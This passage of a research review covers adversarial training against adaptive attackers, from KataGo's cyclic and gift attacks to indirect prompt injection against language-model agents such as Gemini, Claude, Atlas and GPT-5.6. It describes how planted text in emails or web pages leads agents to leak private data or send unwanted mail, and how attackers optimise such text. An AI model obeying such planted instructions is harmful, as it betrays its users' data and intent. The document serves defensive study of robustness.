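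*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) goes further and models no attack during training. It deals with teams in which one member may malfunction or come under an attacker's control, which changes the environment the other members face. The method penalises agents whose actions depend too much on what they have observed, which makes them less likely to follow a teammate that behaves strangely. If the penalty is too large, they also ignore useful information and their performance collapses.

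The paper tests this on six tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II and on robots that must gather in one place. After each team is trained, its policies are frozen and a new adversary is trained to control one member. Teams trained against adversaries could handle the attacks they had seen in training, but the new adversaries defeated them easily. Teams trained with the penalty held up better in both settings, and on ten real robots they earned 14% more reward than the best alternative. Attacks did play some part in developing the method, since the size of the penalty was chosen partly by performance under attack on one of the StarCraft tasks. The paper also notes that training directly against worst-case adversaries may work better when a team can be attacked in only a few ways.

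## Attackers trained anew against the retrained agent: the evidence from Go

An agent retrained against one attacker may still lose to a new one. Gleave and colleagues found this in a game where a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. They retrained the runner against an adversary that won by falling over, and the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. They then froze the retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it, which won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had never touched it.

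Retraining against the adversary alone also made the runner forget how to play a normal opponent. Adding games against a normal opponent to the retraining reduced this problem, though that opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48%. A new adversary beat this runner too.

The runner was not especially skilful, so a better agent might have resisted the attack. Go programs are a harder test because they play far better than any human.

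### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An opponent attacks a Go program by playing unusual but legal moves.

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo tries out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. This search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo evaluates per move. More visits make the program stronger but slower.

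Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim:

1. The adversary plays games against the victim. When it searches for a move, it uses the victim's own network to predict the replies.
2. The adversary learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. Once the adversary wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one with more visits.

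The attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position but doesn't need to see its weights. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary with the same method.

The second adversary found the cyclic attack. It sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring. Meanwhile, it surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% when it used 10 million. Yet the adversary otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it, which shows that beating it is a solvable task. Human experts can also carry out the attack without a computer's help.

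In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator attributes the mistake partly to training data. Groups that form a ring are very rare in ordinary games, so the network evaluates them with rules of thumb that work for other groups. Wu says humans usually understand that these groups are an exception after a few examples, while the network seems to need a great many.

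### First defence: practice from attack positions

KataGo's developers started adversarial training in December 2022. They took positions where the cyclic attack was under way and had KataGo play itself from there. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent, as Go players contributed positions with other kinds of ring. According to a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

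In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the defended program. The original adversary never beat it. But when they trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence, it won 92% of games. The new attack was a slight variant of the old one.

Tseng and colleagues don't state the number of visits used for the 92% figure, but it was probably fairly low. The cyclic adversary they describe in most detail won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

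Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version of the original, before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary found a different weakness, which it exploits with a "gift attack". KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider this network superhuman. It worked less well when KataGo searched more.

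KataGo's developers then added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded with another cyclic adversary, which formed a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The network learned to handle the rings it practised on much better than slightly different ones. KataGo's developers devoted only a tiny share of games to attack positions, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a larger scale.

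### Second defence: nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues then put much more emphasis on attacks. They started from the 2022 version of KataGo, which had no adversarial training, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Retrain the program, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
2. Freeze the program and train the adversary further against it. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or has used up its compute budget.

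In each round, the program soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. It could still beat earlier adversaries, probably because games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data. After nine rounds of retraining, it could beat the original adversary and the eight that had followed. But the ninth new adversary, which the program had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

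The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the program over the same nine rounds. An outside attacker would normally see only the final version, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries without access to the intermediate ones. The first started from the same early checkpoint as the gift attack. It was trained with less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the program, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The second started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

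Retraining therefore seems to have made the program much harder for an attacker to beat when it searches deeply, but it gave less protection at low search. The first of these two adversaries was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), fewer than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo.

The retrained program also became considerably weaker at ordinary Go. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the 2022 version won 66% of games against it. This loss of strength may be one reason KataGo's developers used so few attack positions in their own training.

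### Third defence: a different architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

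The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, a low rate but a remarkable one for an opponent that loses to amateurs. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have this weakness.

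A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers seemed to do better in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which alternated the two types. The original cyclic adversary played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It won 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But Ju, Wu and colleagues trained no new adversary against the mixed network, and the old adversary's 23.91% win rate is high compared with the 2.5% against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, even allowing for the harder starting positions.

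Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. But Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional network still lost most of its games. A better explanation may be that the training data contains few examples of such rings, since humans seldom form them either.

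### Why past attackers were a poor test

In each round of the nine-round experiment, the developer in effect tested the new program against all known adversaries. The program did well nearly every time at 16 visits or more, but these results did not predict what the next adversary would do. Holding out one of the earlier adversaries might not have helped much, because an adaptive attacker can look for a variant that none of them used.

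A human player would see most of these variants as the same attack. The rings differ in size and position, and the stones inside them form different shapes, but the defence is always to capture the inside stones before the adversary captures the ring. The program evidently learned only how to deal with particular kinds of ring, not this general rule.

Most of the weaknesses were probably present before retraining. The ninth adversary also beat all the earlier versions of the program at high search, and Gleave and colleagues' new adversaries beat the original runner. After learning of the gift attack, KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions. Retraining had removed the attack that was easiest to find, and newly trained attackers then found another.

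A newly trained adversary can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program's robustness. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversaries did poorly against the versions of the program they had trained against. A developer who stopped there could have concluded that the defence had worked. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries more likely got stuck refining an inferior attack, since the ninth adversary later beat those versions too. Likewise, at 4,096 visits, the two outside adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games, while the ninth won 59%.

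Knowing when to give up on an attack is difficult. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even at high search. The starting point also matters. An adversary that started from KataGo's own network made no progress in 50 million training steps, while starting from the early checkpoint led to two quite different attacks. A developer should therefore train several adversaries from different starting points and treat the best one as the result.

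### The attacker's compute as a measure of robustness

Since a new adversary could beat every defended program at some level of search, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how much compute it takes to train one. Let $C(\alpha)$ be the compute needed to train an adversary $\alpha$. The robustness of a program $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\alpha} \bigl\{\, C(\alpha) : \Pr[\alpha \text{ beats } \pi] \geq 1 - p \,\bigr\}$$

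where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the program. With $p = 0.5$, this is the cost of the cheapest adversary that wins at least half its games. Dividing it by the program's own training cost gives a relative measure. That ratio can't exceed 1, because an attacker could simply train the same program again and win half the games against the original. The measure makes sense only if the attacker cannot copy the program's weights, since a copy would cost nothing to train.

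Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments give only an upper bound on an agent's robustness, and a better attack could lower that bound.

The table shows how often each adversary won at three levels of search. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was built on, as a share of the total compute used to train the program. Dashes mark settings left out here.

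| Program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | From early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
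| After nine rounds | From original cyclic | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer is so high because that program took only 563 GPU-days to train, a quarter of what the original adversary needed. The additional training against the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, still less than the program's own training.

Measuring an attack's compute as a share of the victim's training compute can hide progress in defense. Training an adversary to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits took 2,223 GPU-days in 2022 and 3,671 in 2024, an increase of 65%. As a share of KataGo's training compute, this was a fall from 10% to 9%, because KataGo had kept training. The absolute figure is more useful to developers who want to know whether an attacker has enough compute for an attack.

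Of those 3,671 GPU-days, only 293 went into the final stage of training, which started from an existing adversary. Someone with access to that earlier adversary could therefore have beaten the 2024 network with about 0.7% of the compute used to train it. Publishing an adversary helps developers test their programs, but it also greatly reduces the compute needed for the next attack.

Some of the evidence favours the defender. Over the nine rounds, retraining the program took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Defending against a known, fixed attack thus takes relatively little compute. The percentages in the table are still low because they compare the adversary's compute with all the compute used to train the program, most of which went into first learning Go.

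The ratio is less reassuring for a developer who has to find the attacks before training on them, because the developer then needs the resources for both. Tseng and colleagues argue that more efficient ways of finding attacks would allow training on many more of them, and that a large enough collection might eventually make a program fully robust. That is possible, but nine rounds were not enough, and the results give little indication of how many would be.

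More search also reduced the win rate of every adversary for which the table gives two figures, in two cases to 5% or less. But going from 512 to 4,096 visits takes about eight times as much computation per move, and the extra search doesn't stop the strongest attacks. The ninth adversary had trained only against a program using up to 512 visits, yet it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

### KataGo since 2024

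In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that, thanks to more hand-made examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because fights between groups can combine in so many ways that the network will probably still misjudge some large ring, however many examples it is trained on.

KataGo's network also changed in 2026, when the project released a transformer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, reports that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misreads complicated fights less often. It gives no results against adversaries. The new network is stronger than the small transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated, so their result may not carry over. But better average play is weak evidence of robustness,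 because the 2022 version was already superhuman when it lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. Testing the new network's robustness would require training an adversary against it, preferably several from different starting points and with at least as much compute as the 3,671 GPU-days used for the 2024 attack.

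## Language-model agents retrained on attacked web pages and tool outputs

An attacker who targets a language-model agent can write almost anything, whereas a Go adversary can only place stones. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or the output of a tool, hoping that the agent will read them and follow them instead of its user. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI retrain their models on such attacks. In most published tests, fewer attacks succeeded after retraining, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on whether the attacker could adapt the text to the retrained model.

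### Planted text as an environment attack

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from Google DeepMind's tests. A user asks the agent to summarise some emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's private information to the attacker. The model receives the user's request, the earlier conversation and the email as one long text, and it does not reliably separate instructions from data. If it follows the instruction in the email, it calls the function for sending mail and sends the information to the attacker.

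The attacker usually can't see the conversation in advance, so the planted text has to work in many different ones. If $u$ is the user's request, $d$ the private data and $x$ the planted text, the attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{u,\,d}\bigl[A(u, d, x)\bigr]$$

where $A$ is 1 if the agent sends $d$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. In practice, the attacker optimises the text on invented conversations. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce.

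The four steps that Chen and colleagues used on grid maps carry over:

1. An attack generator, usually another language model, writes text into a designated place in a simulated task, such as the body of an email.
2. The developer runs the agent and keeps the texts that make it take the planted action.
3. The developer retrains the agent on these cases. Supervised training shows it examples of correct behaviour, while reinforcement learning rewards it for ignoring the text and finishing the task.
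4. The developer tests the agent on new texts, preferably in new tasks and with new tools.

Text allows far more possible attacks than a map does. The wall generator had 198 candidates on its largest maps, while a notice of 256 tokens, the limit that Hashmi and colleagues set, allows about $10^{1280}$ texts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the rest are too many to list. There is also no useful measure of distance between texts, since changing one word can make a harmless notice dangerous, and two attacks may work the same way without sharing a word. Threat models therefore limit where and how much the attacker may write, rather than how far the page may differ from the original.

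### Two questions for every run

When a robot faces a wall, the developer only has to check whether it arrived. With planted text, the developer has to check both whether the agent took the planted action and whether it completed the user's task. An agent can do both, for example by making the purchase the user wanted and also leaking a one-time password. It can also do neither, as when an agent refuses to read any email, which gives it an attack success rate of 0% but makes it fail any task that requires reading email.

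Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, combine the two in one reward. The agent gets 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely, and −1 whenever the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task. These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the agent can either give up, for −0.2, or continue and complete the task safely with probability $p$, with the attack succeeding otherwise. Continuing is better if

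$$p - (1-p) > -0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.4$$

The reward therefore favours continuing even when the attack has a 59% chance of success. To make the agent give up once the risk exceeds 1%, the penalty would have to be about 119 instead of 1. A penalty that large might teach the agent to give up on almost everything, so the developer has to check how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

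Text added to a page normally leaves the agent's task solvable, but text that replaces part of the page may remove information the agent needs. When the attacker in *GPT-Red* replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts and labels that the user's task requires. Hashmi and colleagues do not check whether a task is still solvable after an attack, so some of the failures they count may have been unavoidable.

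### Fixed and adaptive attacks on retrained models

Google DeepMind retrained Gemini 2.5 with supervised examples and reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues used three search methods to find attack texts that worked against earlier models, then had a language model expand these into many thousands. They ran the model on the attacked conversations, with an added warning about private information, to get examples of correct behaviour. They kept an answer only if the model ignored the planted text and carried out the user's request.

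They also held out some tools, so the training data included attacks through email but none through calendar events. After training, they ran the three search methods against Gemini 2.5 itself to find new attack texts. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best text from each search obtained the user's passport number.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
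|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attacker and critic models | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that retraining reduced attack success by an average of about 47%. That figure is in percentage points: the average of the six success rates fell from 89% to 42%, a relative drop of a little over half. But an attacker would choose the best method, and tree search still succeeded in nearly 95% of conversations with the held-out tool. Retraining worked best against random-looking tokens and less well against ordinary language. The training and test attacks came from the same search methods, so the results don't show how well the model would resist a different kind of search.

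Testing only on old attacks would have made the model look much more robust. On 1,799 stored prompts with texts optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. These prompts used five tools that were absent from the training data, so even holding out tools was not enough to expose the weakness. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap between 18% and 94.6%, but Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

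The experiment does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, since Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. The right control would have been a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without attacks. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made natural-language attacks harder to resist, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The evidence on performance without attacks is also indirect. The retrained model scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard, so serious damage is unlikely, but a small loss could have gone undetected.

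The warning alone was surprisingly effective, far more so than retraining in the calendar scenario. Adding it to Gemini 2.0's prompt held tree search's success rate there to 10.8%, and with Gemini 2.5 the rate was 6.2%. However, the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which is a problem when the user wants to share some, and Shi and colleagues expect it may fail against more complicated attacks.

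Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences and found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Some of the defences protect against planted text and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods repeatedly propose texts, score them on the defended model and improve the best ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

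Three of the twelve had trained a model on attacks:

- MetaSecAlign had an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. A search against the defended model reached 96%.
- StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tested, against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.
- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases against the same kind of attacker.

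The increase from 2% to 96% comes both from the search adapting to the model and from it getting many more tries than a list of stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. Their results are strong evidence against claims of near-complete robustness, but they are compatible with a defence that stops careless attackers or makes attacks require more computation.

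All three defences had trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image classifiers that training gives meaningful robustness only if the attacks keep adapting to the model, and only against the kind of attack used in training. The finding therefore doesn't show how well an agent would do if its attacker learned alongside it.

Automated search also missed attacks that people found. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A large group with varied ideas has an advantage over one search method, but the real attackers of a popular product would have the same advantage.

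Adaptive attacks are sometimes weaker than older attacks optimised on the undefended model. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences that required no retraining, each with three kinds of search, and found that the older attacks did better in eight of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences make the search signal noisy without making the model much safer. Developers should therefore test against both kinds of attack.

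### Developers' trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to defeat the browser agent in Atlas. Before choosing its final text, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator and see the agent's full reasoning and actions. This should give it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

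The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent mainly on attacks that still succeed, but it does not say whether this training uses reinforcement learning, supervised examples or both.

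OpenAI published no success rates for the retrained Atlas agent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected an injection attempt and flagged it to the user. If that attempt was the resignation email, the detection is weak evidence, because OpenAI had used that attack to improve the defences. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

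*GPT-Red*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes training an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time by reinforcement learning. The attacker may test drafts on a defender before submitting a final text. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

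The variety of defenders matters for much the same reason as the variety of adversaries did for Vinitsky and colleagues' walking robots. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In an experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

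OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. For one test, OpenAI ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded against an earlier model, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. This made the test attacks harder to resist than the training attacks, which a random split would not have done. In other tests, it held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. Errors in the automatic grading keep any model from reaching 100% in some tests.

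In an adaptive test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. None of the competition's human-written attacks worked, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. Those attacks are the easier test because they are a fixed set written before GPT-5.6 existed.

The adaptive result is encouraging, but GPT-Red had already supplied the training attacks. It had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 but had not learned from a long series of attacks on that model. In Go, attackers that trained further against the retrained program found new ways to win. A corresponding test would continue GPT-Red's training against a frozen GPT-5.6 and preferably also train a second attacker from a different starting point, but OpenAI reports doing neither.

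OpenAI's summary of *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red did better partly because it could test draft attacks on the model first. GPT-5.5, used as an attacker, did about as well as people when it lacked this access and much better when it had it.

According to the same summary, 0.05% of the direct prompt injections that GPT-Red writes still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks come in a user or developer message and contradict a higher-ranking instruction, so the figure does not apply to text planted in a web page. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no sign that the model had become safer by refusing legitimate requests.

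### Training attacker and agent together

Academic groups have tried similar methods on smaller models, and their comparisons help show which parts of the training matter. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on tool-using tasks in which the attacker can plant several texts in one run and revise the later ones after seeing how the agent reacted. They used four stages:

1. The attacker learns from examples of successful attacks.
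2. Attacker and agent train against each other by reinforcement learning.
3. Some training runs replace the current opponent with an earlier version, so that the agent keeps practising against old attacks and the attacker meets varied defences.
4. The saved attackers then attack two other language models. The agent learns by supervised training from 5,760 runs, most of them runs in which these models resisted the attack and completed the task.

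Stages 2 and 3 happen together, and the comparison leaves out one or more of the components. The fixed attacks in the table are standard templates. The adaptive attacks come from one trained attacker that can revise its texts during a run.

| Training of the agent | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Task completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
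| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against a learning attacker | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| With earlier opponents added | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| With supervised examples added | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training on fixed attacks reduced the success of those attacks by 62%, but reduced the success of adaptive attacks by only 25%. Training against a learning attacker improved the second figure slightly. Most of the improvement came from the supervised examples, so joint training alone does not explain the final 0.2%. Joint training did contribute indirectly. In experiments with the same teachers and the same amount of data, the supervised stage worked better when it started from the jointly trained agent, and also when its examples came from runs against the saved attackers.

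The 0.2% is two or three successful attacks in 1,187 cases. The attacker could respond to what happened during a run, but its weights were the same for every agent in the comparison and had not been trained against the finished agent. In the terms used earlier for held-out tests, it is adaptive within a run and fixed between runs. The agent completed 80.5% of unattacked tasks after training, compared with 77.9% before.

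Hashmi and colleagues also adapt the tasks to the agent, reasoning that it learns nothing from a task it always solves. Their 4-billion-parameter agent trains in a web world model, a language model that predicts the page that follows each action. This lets them invent tasks without building a website for each.

The first stage has no attacks, and a task generator earns reward for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. In the second stage, an adversary learns to write notices and earns reward only when they turn the agent's success into failure. Hashmi and colleagues replay the agent's successful runs up to a certain step and insert the notice there. If three of four such runs now fail, the adversary earns 0.75, minus a penalty if the notice resembles its other ones.

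*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) takes a simpler approach and sets the attacker's reward to the negative of the agent's average reward for safety and usefulness. The attacker also writes the user's request and the tool definitions, so it could increase its reward by making a task impossible, unless some other check prevents this. Maze generators trained to minimise the agent's return have the same problem. An adversary rewarded for turning success into failure is less prone to it, although the notice it inserts could still make a task impossible.

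After both stages, Hashmi and colleagues' agent completed 81.3% of unattacked tasks, up from 74.9%. Against the adversaries from its own training, completion rose from 48.1% to 57.5%. About two thirds of that 9.4-point gain came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any attacks. However, an agent that skipped the first stage and had only adversarial training reached 57.0%. Evidently, the two kinds of training teach some of the same skills, and getting better at ordinary tasks also makes an agent harder to disrupt.

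For a more independent test, Hashmi and colleagues used Kimi-K3, a much larger model that had played no part in training, as the attacker. Task completion rose from 23.0% for the original agent to 30.7% for the retrained one, which still failed more than two thirds of the tasks. They did not run the first-stage agent against Kimi-K3, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on attacks.

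Results in the simulated web may also be too favourable. The original agent completed 74.9% of unattacked tasks there, as judged by another language model, but only 25.6% in a real browser with a strict check of the submitted form. After the first stage, the browser figure rose to 44.4%, so much of the learned skill carried over. The agents trained on attacks never ran in the real browser, so it is unknown whether their robustness carries over.

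*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains the agent against all earlier versions of the attacker, to keep the two from cycling through the same strategies. It reports that fewer attacks succeed against the trained agent than against the original model, and that the trained agent completes more tasks. *CoDeL* (2026) uses tree search to develop attacks alongside the agent, and trains the agent on a mix of attacked and clean cases.

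### Success over repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$$

or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on simulated web content with planted instructions, rewarding the model when it recognises the instructions and refuses to follow them. It tested several models in its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded.

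| Model | Model alone | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These rates can reasonably be compared because the attacker and the number of attempts per environment were the same. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 is more robust than the other models, but the improved safeguards make a larger difference than the choice of model. These safeguards include classifiers that scan untrusted content and flag likely attacks. As with Gemini, there is no version of the same model without the adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how much that training contributed.

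If attempts were independent, a rate of 1.4% would mean that the attacker succeeds at least once in about 76% of environments. But attempts in the same environment share the task, the model and often the technique. Suppose the average rate is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts in each environment:

- If half the environments have a 2% chance per attempt and the rest are completely safe, the attacker succeeds in about 43% of them.
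- If 1% of environments fail every time and the rest never do, the attacker succeeds in only 1%.
- If the attacker succeeds exactly once in every environment, perhaps after learning from its failures, it succeeds in all of them.

With the same average success rate per attempt, the attacker could therefore succeed at least once in anywhere from 1% to 100% of environments. Differences between environments reduce this share below the 63% expected from independent attempts, while learning from failed attempts can raise it. Because attempts in the same environment are not independent, the measured rates are also less precise than their sample sizes suggest. Anthropic counted between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each rate, but these would cover only 22 to 32 environments if the attacker used all 100 attempts in each.

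Real attackers may have fewer chances than the test allows, because a monitoring system can notice repeated attempts and block the sender. Attackers can avoid this by practising elsewhere. GPT-Red used a simulation to prepare its attack on an AI-run vending machine, then attacked the real system and got an expensive item repriced at $0.50. Shi and colleagues' search methods made about 1,500 to 12,500 queries to produce an attack text against Gemini 2.5. The victim would see only the finished text, which the attacker could also send to thousands of users at once.

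Success rates from different developers therefore cannot be ranked against one another. The four main accounts differ in almost everything that affects the number:

| Agent | Retraining | Test attacks | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Fixed and adaptive | Share of conversations in which a text works; for adaptive attacks, the best text found, without outside safeguards |
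| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reinforcement learning | Adaptive | Share of all attempts, up to 100 per environment, with and without safeguards |
| Atlas browser agent | Adversarial training, method not specified | Newly found attacks | No rate published |
| GPT-5.6 | Reinforcement learning | Fixed and adaptive | For the adaptive test, average share of GPT-Red's attempts, without system-level safeguards |

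Gemini's 94.6% and Claude's 1.4% are hard to compare because the first comes from one carefully optimised text, while the second is an average that includes many poor attempts against a model with extra safeguards. A more useful report would plot the share of environments in which an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with and without safeguards, alongside the share of user tasks completed.
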